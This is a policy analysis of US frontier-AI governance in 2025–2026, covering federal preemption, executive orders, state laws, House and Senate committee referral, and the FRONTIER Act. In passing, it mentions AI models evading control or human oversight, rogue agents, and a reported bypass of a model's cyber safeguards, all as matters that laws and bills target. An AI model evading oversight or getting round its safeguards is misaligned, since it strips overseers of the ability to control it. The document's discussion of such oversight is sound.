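The order also told White House advisers to prepare a proposal for Congress, which they published on 20 March 2026. This National Policy Framework is a nonbinding four-page list of priorities. In it, the advisers ask for targeted preemption and warn against vague standards and open-ended liability, according to *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026). Trump's order had barred them from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, state use of AI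 and most data centre matters. The exception for child safety would have answered one of Blackburn's main objections in 2025. She published her own draft two days before the framework, and Alston & Bird find that the two differed notably on developers' liability.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, welcomed the framework. Its economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue as businesses adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) rightly treats the estimate with caution, because it depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

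In June, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a House draft that would have preempted state laws for only three years. An AI safety group still thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the freeze because they feared companies would use it to challenge state protections in court. Supporters of preemption had by then reduced the proposed period from ten years to five to three, and Trahan has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

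After all of this, the administration still needed Congress for preemption, which the industry wanted most. That is strong evidence that companies have good reason to lobby Congress on preemption, but much weaker evidence about everything else they want from government.

### Decisions made outside Congress

The White House can sometimes stop a state law without a federal one. In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, proposed a frontier AI bill, HB 286. It covered developers that used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, with the heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million a year. These larger companies would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. Employees who reported problems could have sued over retaliation.

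On 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), which takes the letter's wording from The Next Web, reports that a Utah House committee had approved the bill without dissent but that it died in the state Senate. Keith (2026) says in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia withdrew it. Both accounts could be true if he withdrew the bill after it stalled in the Senate.

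The White House got its way here with only a letter, though perhaps only for a year. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5% and plans to bring the bill back. A federal statute that preempted the bill would be much harder for him to get around.

Companies also lobby the states directly. CCIA opposed SB 5, a broad AI bill in Connecticut, at a hearing in March 2026 and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it. Companies have also lobbied on frontier AI legislation in California, New York and Illinois. In California, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harms, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.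 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

For a company worried about binding rules on catastrophic risk, these states mattered at least as much as Congress, because they passed such rules while Congress was still arguing about whether to allow them.

The White House can also move much faster than Congress, so a well-timed objection there may achieve more than months of work on a bill. In May 2026 Trump called off an order on oversight of advanced models hours before he was due to sign it. Semafor, citing unnamed people, reported that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sacks had persuaded the White House to stop, and that OpenAI supported the order. PYMNTS notes that Musk publicly denied pressing for the delay. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes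 a source as saying that Trump "just hates regulation", so he may not have needed much persuading.

Less than two weeks later, Trump signed a weaker version as Order 14409. It encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access to a new model before release, down from 90 in an earlier outline, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The National Security Agency will decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The shorter period clearly favoured industry, though nobody outside the White House can be sure whose objections produced it.

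Ten days after that order, the Commerce Department went much further and told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To make sure it complied, Anthropic shut both models off for every customer, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports. The government was concerned about a possible way to get around Fable 5's safeguards against some cybersecurity uses, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position. It restored customers' access to Fable 5 on 1 July, *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports.

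This is probably the best counterexample to the claim that agencies matter less because none has general authority over frontier models. The Commerce Department used a power over exports that Congress had granted for other purposes, and as a result Anthropic, one of the leading developers, took its best products off the market for almost three weeks. A good relationship with a few Commerce officials could have mattered more to the company that month than any bill in Congress. Chip makers have a similar reason to court the administration, which decides whether they can sell advanced chips to China.

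### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a weaker counterexample. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it with Trump, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It commits each company to four layers of control:

- monitoring of its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for hacking that nobody intended;
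- an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent board members that receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and AMD's Lisa Su attended the White House meeting without signing.

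A company that signed could therefore hire a lenient auditor, or drop the commitment later, without breaking any law. Making the same controls mandatory would take legislation or regulations, and the accord's text, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, leaves that possibility open. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. If Congress later writes an auditing law, it may well start from those standards, which would give the six companies early influence over the law's wording. The companies might instead argue that the accord makes a law unnecessary.

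### Reported lobbying and actual decisions

Federal lobbying reports give a poor picture of how companies could have influenced these decisions.

| Decision | Who made it | What LDA reports could show |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of the moratorium, July 2025 | Senate | Lobbyists' contacts with the Senate |
| Order 14365, December 2025 | President | Lobbyists' contacts with the White House |
| Defeat of Utah's HB 286, 2026 | Utah's Senate and the bill's sponsor | Contacts with the White House, but not with Utah's legislators |
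| Connecticut's SB 5, 2026 | Legislature and governor | No contacts with either |
| Order 14409, June 2026 | President | Lobbyists' contacts, but often not chief executives' calls |
| Order to restrict Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Commerce Department | Contacts with senior officials, but not with most career staff |
| White House accord, September 2026 | President and six companies | Lobbyists' contacts, but often not the executives' own talks |

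Congress made only one of these seven decisions, but it looks more central to AI policy than it has been because the forms cover it more fully than other parts of government.

The table has the opposite bias, because it includes only events, and lobbying in Congress often aims to prevent them. If a committee chair shelves a bill that would require testing, a developer that opposes the requirement has succeeded, but there is no event to list.

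### Why state laws increase lobbying in Congress

State laws also give companies more reason to lobby Congress. A developer can often apply one state's frontier model rules everywhere, but a single federal standard becomes more valuable once several states set different deadlines, definitions and reporting duties. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Most probably have little to do with catastrophic risk, so the count overstates the burden on frontier developers, but it helps explain why the wider industry cares so much about preemption.

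The burden depends on how much the laws differ. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, points to a real conflict in online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they can keep to do so. But if other states follow New York in moving closer to California's approach to frontier models, complying with all of them may cost little more than complying with one. Companies would then have less need for a federal law, unless they also wanted weaker rules.

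State laws also give groups that want tighter regulation more leverage in Congress. If no state regulated frontier AI, companies could be content with an inactive Congress. Because some states do, companies need Congress to pass something, and advocates can demand testing or incident reporting in return for their support. Sacks has accused Anthropic of exploiting this, calling it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy". Anthropic did support state regulation, but Sacks overstates its role. State legislators had their own reasons, and Fiefia argues that they acted because Congress hadn't.

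Federal proposals also make state lobbying matter more. The Utah bill and the FRONTIER Act both set their threshold at 10^26 operations, so a definition that a company negotiates in one bill may also appear in the other. State officials now lobby Congress too. In 2025, more than 260 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the moratorium.

The November elections will probably add to the pressure. Democrats took full control of six more state governments and now hold 30 governorships, according to Lau and colleagues. Many Democratic candidates promised action on data centres and digital surveillance. At a discussion in Washington on 1 December, Schruers expected some movement on a federal law but doubted that it would be comprehensive, and neither Fiefia nor Butler expected such a law within a year. Most state legislatures start their new sessions in January, so companies could face several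 more state laws before Congress decides whether to preempt them.

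## How are AI bills assigned to committees?

Neither chamber's rules list artificial intelligence as a subject of committee jurisdiction. Officials refer an AI bill according to what it would do, which agency would do it and where similar bills have gone before. The House often sends a bill to several committees, while the Senate normally sends it to only one. Because referral depends largely on a bill's contents, its drafters can often influence which committee chair will be able to stop it.

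### The House can send a bill to several committees

House Rule X lists the subjects that each standing committee handles. For example, Energy and Commerce has "interstate and foreign commerce generally", and Armed Services has "common defense generally". The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Jurisdiction and Referral* traces most of the list to 19th- and 20th-century precedents that Congress codified in 1946, and finds gaps and overlaps despite several later revisions. At least three committees can claim jurisdiction over trade, according to the agency's *Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes*. Energy and Commerce covers foreign commerce, Foreign Affairs covers international economic policy, and Ways and Means covers reciprocal trade agreements.

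House Rule XII, which governs referral, requires the Speaker to let every committee with jurisdiction over a provision consider that provision "to the maximum extent feasible". In practice, the House Parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on procedure, refers bills on the Speaker's behalf. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House* explains that members can argue their case to the Parliamentarian when a bill's subject is contested or unclear.

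If a bill falls under several committees' jurisdiction, the Parliamentarian names one as the primary committee, based on the bill's main subject. The others can receive the bill at the same time (an additional referral) or after the primary committee finishes with it (a sequential referral). Each committee gets the whole text but may act only on the parts within its jurisdiction. The Speaker can also split a bill and send the pieces to different committees, but rarely does.

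The primary committee has much more power than the others because it seldom faces a deadline, so its chair can hold a bill indefinitely. Once the primary committee reports the bill to the House, the Speaker usually sets a deadline for the remaining committees, and the bill moves on without any committee that misses the deadline. The chair of an additional committee can bargain over the text and cause some delay, but usually can't kill a bill that the primary committee and the Speaker want.

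These rules apply to bills. Committees have more freedom to hold hearings and investigate, and their oversight overlaps more often than their power over bills does, as the Congressional Research Service notes. A committee that holds a hearing on rogue AI agents might never receive a bill about them.

### The Senate usually picks one committee

Senate Rule XXV lists each committee's subjects, much as Rule X does in the House. Under Rule XVII, a disputed bill goes to the committee whose subject "predominates" in it. The presiding officer formally makes the referral, on the advice of the Senate Parliamentarian. Senators can appeal the referral to the full Senate but very rarely do.

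Suppose a bill is mostly about testing frontier models but also lets victims sue developers. In the House, the Judiciary Committee could get an additional referral for the part about lawsuits. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee would probably get the whole bill. Senators on the Judiciary Committee who disliked the liability section would have to negotiate with the Commerce chair or seek changes on the floor.

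Senate committees can share a bill if no senator objects. Rule XVII also allows the two party leaders to jointly propose a shared referral, but senators rarely use that procedure.

The majority leader can use Rule XIV to bypass committees and put a bill directly on the list of measures awaiting floor action. The committee chair then can't block the bill, but it still needs 60 votes.

### Which committees cover which AI questions?

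The table shows the committees with the strongest formal claim to each question. It is based on the chambers' rules and, for many of the agencies, on a guide for congressional staff by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The guide is useful, but it gets the Senate Commerce Committee's full name wrong and leaves out the Appropriations Committees.

| Question | House committee | Senate committee | Agency overseen |
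|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing and standards | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including CAISI |
| Commercial duties and preemption | Energy and Commerce | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | FTC, Commerce Department |
| Liability | Judiciary | Judiciary | None; courts decide claims |
| Cybersecurity and infrastructure | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
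| Biological risk | Energy and Commerce; Homeland Security | Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions; Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Health and Human Services Department, Homeland Security Department |
| Chip exports | Foreign Affairs | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs | BIS |
| Military use | Armed Services | Armed Services | Defense Department |
| Intelligence | Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence | Select Committee on Intelligence | National Security Agency, CIA and others |
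| Funding for CAISI and BIS | Appropriations, through its Commerce, Justice, Science subcommittee | Appropriations, through its Commerce, Justice, Science subcommittee | Commerce Department |

The chambers differ mainly in the first two rows. Senate Commerce covers both technical standards and the regulation of business, which the House divides between the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee. A bill that directs CAISI to write tests and requires companies to pass them can stay in one Senate committee but will probably go to two in the House.

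Neither chamber's rules list preemption as a separate subject, so a preemption bill usually goes to the committee that handles the subject of the state laws it would displace. A bill that overrides state rules on safety reports naturally belongs with the commerce committees, while the judiciary committees have a strong claim to one that limits lawsuits in state courts.

Export controls are an exception to the usual pairing of committees with departments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers them, is part of the Commerce Department, but House and Senate rules assign export controls to House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking. A company that wants both looser chip rules and lighter testing requirements therefore has to deal with different authorising committees, even though one cabinet secretary runs both programmes.

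CISA helps protect critical infrastructure in general, but a bill on the electricity grid could go to House Energy and Commerce or Senate Energy and Natural Resources as well as to the committees that oversee CISA. The assignment of a bill on biological risk depends largely on whether it treats the danger as a public health problem or as a weapon.

The same two appropriations subcommittees fund CAISI and BIS, along with the FBI, NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF). A law authorising generous funding for either agency does not give it priority in the subcommittees' spending decisions.

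### How drafting steers a bill

Most of Rule X describes broad subjects, but it names NIST explicitly and assigns it to the Science Committee. A House bill that gives work to NIST, or to CAISI within it, will therefore usually involve Science. A different agency or legal instrument can take a similar policy elsewhere. Here are some ways to encourage the testing of frontier models, each with its most likely primary committee in the House:

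- CAISI publishes voluntary tests: Science.
- Developers must pass a test before they sell a model: Energy and Commerce.
- Developers need an export licence for a model with dangerous capabilities: Foreign Affairs.
- The Pentagon may buy only tested models: Armed Services.
- Victims may sue a developer that skipped a test: Judiciary.
- Developers get a tax credit for testing: Ways and Means.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee has already advanced an AI export bill, the ENFORCE Act, according to the Future of Life Institute. The bill would let the President require licences to export AI systems that could help with weapons of mass destruction or evade human oversight.

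Sponsors can use these differences to find a sympathetic chair. They can also leave out a clause that would give another committee a claim to the bill. *Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes* (Oleszek 2007) includes drafting among the ways to limit such disputes. But the omitted clause may be important. If a sponsor removes a right to sue to avoid Judiciary, developers have one less reason to be careful.

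A bill's wording doesn't fully determine its committee assignment, because the Parliamentarian looks at what the bill would do and may informally consider which committees the sponsor sits on. Two bills that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote in 2026 show how much sponsors can still change the assignment by redrafting.

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state laws for three years, on 4 June 2026. Both sit on House Energy and Commerce, according to Hujber. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them in publishing the 269-page text for comment. Because they didn't introduce it as a bill, the Parliamentarian never had to refer it to a committee.

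The draft would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, called a frontier AI framework. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* also describes reports on each new model and fines of up to $1 million a day. Developers would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident to CAISI, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

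CAISI would also have licensed private "independent verification organisations" to audit these companies. The draft would have written CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who supported the draft, said in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that he was already seeking more money for CAISI through the fiscal 2027 spending process.

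The preemption clause covered state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not general laws, common-law claims or rules on how people use AI. Roll Call reports that Trahan's office expected the clause to displace a California law on disclosing training data, as well as the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the existing floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling.

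Much of the draft had little to do with frontier safety. If the sponsors had introduced it unchanged, its contents would probably have brought in at least seven House committees:

- **Energy and Commerce:** developers' safety duties, audits and preemption.
- **Science:** CAISI, NSF grants, research computing and testbeds for AI systems.
- **Judiciary:** higher penalties for fraud that uses AI, and for impersonating federal officials.
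- **Education and Workforce:** school programmes, labour forecasts and notices of AI-related layoffs.
- **Homeland Security:** CISA grants and the renewal of a law on sharing information about cyber threats.
- **Oversight and Government Reform:** special federal pay for AI experts and new questions in Census Bureau surveys.
- **Foreign Affairs:** coalitions with other countries on AI standards.

Ways and Means might also have claimed part of the bill, because the draft gave the US Trade Representative a say in whether China could join those coalitions. This list is an inference from the rules, but a comparable House bill had a similarly wide referral. The *American Leadership in AI Act*, H.R. 8516, also opens with CAISI and covers many subjects, and its referral includes Oversight and Government Reform, Education and Workforce, Judiciary, and Ways and Means.

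Energy and Commerce would probably have been the primary committee for the Great American AI Act, though Science would have had a good argument because so much of the text covered CAISI and research. In the Senate, a bill like this would most likely have gone to Commerce alone, even though its workforce sections would normally belong to the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee.

### The FRONTIER Act

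UIDP, a network of universities and companies, expected members to introduce parts of the draft as separate bills. It also reported that House Science was ready to consider the research and standards provisions. On 23 July the same six members introduced a much shorter bill that kept mainly the rules for frontier developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, leaves out the draft's workforce, fraud and research sections and its whistleblower protections.

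It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The duties then increase with the size of the developer:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A "large" developer must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, hire an independent auditor every year and register with the department. This applies to companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.
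- A "very large" developer must also retain a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months. The thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

The annual auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, while the verification organisation judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Verification is the stronger requirement, because a company could pass the audit by following a weak framework. The bill requires verification only for the very largest developers, whereas the June draft required it for any frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue. But the bill's new spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers, which the June threshold could have missed.

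The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that doesn't appear in the summary of the June draft. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, with renewals possible. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

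No federal official, including the President, could use any other power to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might have prevented the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic, which relied on export powers. The department could argue that it acted on a national security concern short of imminent catastrophe. If courts rejected that argument, similar decisions would fall under a law that the commerce committees oversee, instead of export law, which House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking oversee.

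The preemption clause is narrower than the June version but has no expiry date. It covers state requirements on catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws to developers.

The clause would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas, but "new" is open to dispute. A state might argue that an obligation already in force isn't new, so its frontier law remains enforceable. A developer would answer that the ban on enforcement makes little sense unless it covers existing laws. For companies that must comply with California's SB 53, the meaning of "new" could matter more than the rest of the clause.

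### Where the FRONTIER Act went

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to Energy and Commerce on the day it was introduced, with an additional referral to Science. The House did not refer it to Judiciary, Homeland Security or Foreign Affairs.

Energy and Commerce was the obvious primary committee. The bill regulates companies, and its definitions repeatedly use the phrase "interstate or foreign commerce", which closely matches the committee's entry in Rule X. But the phrase doesn't prove that the drafters were trying to choose a committee. Congress gets much of its power over business from its authority to regulate commerce, so they also had a constitutional reason to use those words.

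The choice of agency also favoured Energy and Commerce. In the June draft, as Cybersecurity Dive notes, CAISI would have certified the verification organisations. The July bill gives that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and doesn't mention CAISI or NIST, which removes the clearest reason to involve the Science Committee. The bill also sends the annual report on the verification market to Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce, and sends none of its reports specifically to Science.

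The Science Committee got the additional referral anyway, without a published explanation. The Parliamentarian may have thought that methods for assessing frontier models were close enough to research and technical standards. The bill also takes its definition of AI from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which came largely from the Science Committee. Obernolte, the lead sponsor, chairs the committee's research subcommittee. None of these reasons is certain, but the referral suggests that a committee can receive a bill even when the bill leaves out the agency it oversees.

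Judiciary's absence is more surprising. The bill creates a crime, protects verification organisations from most lawsuits and gives one federal court exclusive power to review emergency orders. It also requires the Commerce Secretary to notify both Judiciary Committees of those orders. Under Rule XII, these provisions seem to be good grounds for an additional referral. The Speaker could still make a sequential referral if Energy and Commerce reported the bill, but Judiciary would then be working to a deadline on another committee's text.

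For a lobbyist, this makes the chair and staff of Energy and Commerce much more important than anyone on Science or Judiciary. In June, a company worried about a workforce provision might have needed help from Education and Workforce. By July the provision was gone, and the company had no reason to contact that committee about the bill. There is no direct evidence that the sponsors shortened the draft to reduce the number of committees. They may have done it because a smaller bill is easier to explain and gives opponents less to attack.

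### Trahan's November rewrite

The next version may not be bipartisan. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan may advance her rewrite without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The rewrite would leave stricter state laws in place, so the federal standard would be a minimum rather than the maximum that Carson complained about. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits where companies rely on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to develop its own successors largely without people.

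This is a big change from June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the act's two sponsors arguing that lasting AI policy has to be "written by both parties". Trahan won't need Republican votes to get a bill through Energy and Commerce in January, but the bill will need some in the Senate.

If Trahan introduces the rewrite in the next Congress, it will get a new number and a new referral. Energy and Commerce would almost certainly remain the primary committee, because the change to preemption doesn't alter the bill's main subject. The Science Committee's role is harder to predict. Its claim to jurisdiction would be stronger if Trahan asked CAISI to write the tests for self-improving systems, and a little weaker without Obernolte as lead sponsor.

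### How committees gain new subjects

*Turf Wars* (1997), by the political scientist David King, explains how committees gain jurisdiction. King distinguishes the jurisdiction written in the rules from "common law" jurisdiction, which builds up through individual referrals. When a new subject appears, several committees may have a plausible claim to it. Ambitious members hold hearings to show that their committee understands the subject, and write bills that fit its existing jurisdiction. The parliamentarians then refer the bills to the committee with the closest related work, and each referral makes the next similar one easier.

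The House follows precedent quite strictly. According to the Congressional Research Service, a referral supports later referrals of the same type to the same committee, even if the first was an uncorrected mistake. If a bill becomes law, the House presumes that amendments to that law belong to the committee where the bill originated. Committees sometimes also sign agreements about their boundaries, but these can't override Rule X.

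AI fits King's account well. The 2020 initiative act gave Science an early claim to federal AI research, and two sections of the Great American AI Act would have amended that law. The FRONTIER Act's referral now gives Energy and Commerce a precedent for regulating frontier developers. Homeland Security or Foreign Affairs could still build their own claims through bills on cyberattacks or exports.

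But a single referral is weak evidence that the boundary between committees is settled. The Parliamentarian could treat a bill on self-improving AI or emergency shutdowns as a new subject, and a bill that gave most of the work to CAISI could reasonably go to Science first. A law would give the committee that handled it a much stronger claim to later bills. If Congress passed something like the FRONTIER Act, Energy and Commerce could expect to handle changes to the law's thresholds, audits and emergency powers for many years.

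This helps explain why members defend jurisdiction even over bills that are unlikely to pass. The Congressional Research Service quotes one House chairman as saying, "Nobody in this institution gives up jurisdiction they believe is rightfully theirs." Lau and colleagues report that in November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI for the same reason.

King's account only partly applies to frontier AI. Party leaders can negotiate AI provisions into the NDAA without waiting for the committees that would normally handle them. The House can also change Rule X by majority vote when it adopts new rules on 3 January, and could give any committee jurisdiction over AI. But King found that earlier revisions mostly formalized boundaries that referrals had already created. If the House follows that pattern, Energy and Commerce has the best claim to regulating frontier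 developers, and Science has the best claim to the standards and research behind that regulation.

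## Which Senate committees handle the safety of frontier models?

The Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee handles most of the Senate's work on frontier model safety. The Judiciary Committee held the best-known early hearings on AI risk, and a subcommittee of Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September 2026, but those two committees have had less control over the main bills. When Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed mandatory testing of frontier models, the Senate sent their bill to Commerce, where neither of them sits.

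Senators have produced many more hearings and proposals than committee votes.

| Stage | Main examples |
|---|---|
| Hearings | Judiciary, three in 2023; Commerce, May 2025 |
| Inquiries | Homeland Security subcommittee on OpenAI, September 2026 |
| Proposals without published bill text | Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023; Klobuchar's safety bill, September 2026; Cantwell's framework, October 2026 |
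| Bills introduced since 2025 | S. 2938 on testing; S. 2937 on liability; S. 2750 on regulatory waivers; Sanders's ban on superintelligence |
| Bills a committee approved in 2024 | S. 4178 and S. 3312 (Commerce); S. 4495 (Homeland Security) |
| Laws enacted | None of these |

### Commerce and the AI safety institute

On 31 July 2024 the Commerce Committee approved S. 4178, the Future of AI Innovation Act. Maria Cantwell, who then chaired the committee, was one of the bill's sponsors. The bill would have given the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, a basis in law, which it still lacks. The Future of Life Institute lists this kind of authorisation first among the committee's actions on AI.

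At the same meeting the committee approved S. 3312, by John Thune, a South Dakota Republican who is now the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. It would have required companies to assess the risks of AI systems in critical uses and certify that they met testing standards. Companies would largely have certified their own compliance, which made the bill easier for industry to accept but a weak check on careless developers. The full Senate passed neither bill, and both lapsed in January 2025.

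Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, tried again in 2026 with S. 3952, which Cantwell co-sponsored. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes it as a bill to write the Commerce Department's AI centre into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. Developers could ignore those standards without penalty, but a later law requiring testing could build on them.

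Ted Cruz, who took over as chair in 2025, started with a very different priority, which was to relax federal rules for AI companies. That September he introduced the SANDBOX Act, S. 2750, which would create a regulatory sandbox where companies could try out products under looser rules. A company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to have federal rules waived or modified for two years, with renewals for up to ten years in total. It would have to describe the risks and how it planned to limit them.

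The SANDBOX Act matters less for frontier safety than for AI in heavily regulated fields such as medicine. Few federal rules apply specifically to frontier models, so developers have little to seek waivers from. But together with Cruz's attempt to freeze state AI laws, the bill suggests that a year before he began negotiating over catastrophic risk, he saw excessive regulation as the greater danger.

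### The Klobuchar bill

By September 2026, Cruz was working with Klobuchar and Thune on a bill about the worst risks from frontier models. Aides told Roll Call that it built on the legislation Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). According to Klobuchar, government experts would help to check and test frontier models under the bill, and developers would have to cooperate with them. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, describes the bill as targeting nuclear and biological threats that AI makes possible.

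The senators hadn't released a text, but Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) gives an outline based on a Senate aide and lobbyists who knew about the talks. The negotiators were discussing four main elements:

- a "duty of care", meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm;
- power for the Commerce Secretary to demand proof of those precautions and to send in government auditors to test a company's products;
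- a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block the release of a model it considered unsafe;
- a ban on states enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models.

Reuters couldn't establish what would count as "reasonable". The strength of the bill depended heavily on that definition, so lobbyists on both sides had good reason to focus on it. If a developer only had to match normal industry practice, it could comply by doing what its competitors did, even if all of them did too little. A stricter definition might require a company to show, before release, that its model couldn't give meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon.

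The role of the courts was also unsettled. The FRONTIER Act in the House would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model without a judge's approval, and the developer could then challenge the order in court. Requiring the government to persuade a judge first would better protect companies from mistaken or politically motivated orders, but it would delay action when a model was already causing harm. The Senate negotiators hadn't decided how much power to give the government, though they expected companies to be able to challenge its decisions.

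### How the talks stalled

On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) still considered it the most likely vehicle for action that year, but Cantwell had publicly raised concerns about it, and the senators disagreed over how far to go.

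Cantwell had given feedback but wasn't part of the negotiations. She opposed a light-touch approach, and she opposed preempting state laws if the federal standard was too weak. As the committee's senior Democrat, she couldn't stop a markup, but her opposition would have made it hard to call the result bipartisan or to find 60 votes on the floor.

Time was also short. Thune told reporters on 15 September that he didn't know whether the bill would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, saw no proposal ready for a vote. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee wouldn't act before the election. Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

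Cruz's position is somewhat unclear. He called the warnings about AI "scary stuff" on television and said he was frustrated by the lack of agreement. Yet around the same time he shared posts questioning whether Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned with a dire public warning, was coordinating with nonprofits that give to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. In early October, Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges" in AI safety and a federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws, according to Roll Call.

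Cruz would probably accept narrow federal rules on mass harm if they replaced state rules on the same risks. That is a real change from the 2025 moratorium, which offered no federal safety rules in exchange. He was still far from Cantwell, who wanted strong federal rules before giving up any state ones.

Even an agreement between them might not have produced a law. President Trump said in mid-September that the government already had adequate powers over AI companies, which Reuters took as a sign that he wouldn't sign new rules. He also called the alarm about AI a "hoax". Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, publicly disagreed with that description, but he wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, after which Congress could make some of them law.

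By November, Cruz was talking about the next Congress, in which he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. He will no longer control the committee's agenda then, but his support could help a bill win the Republican votes it will need.

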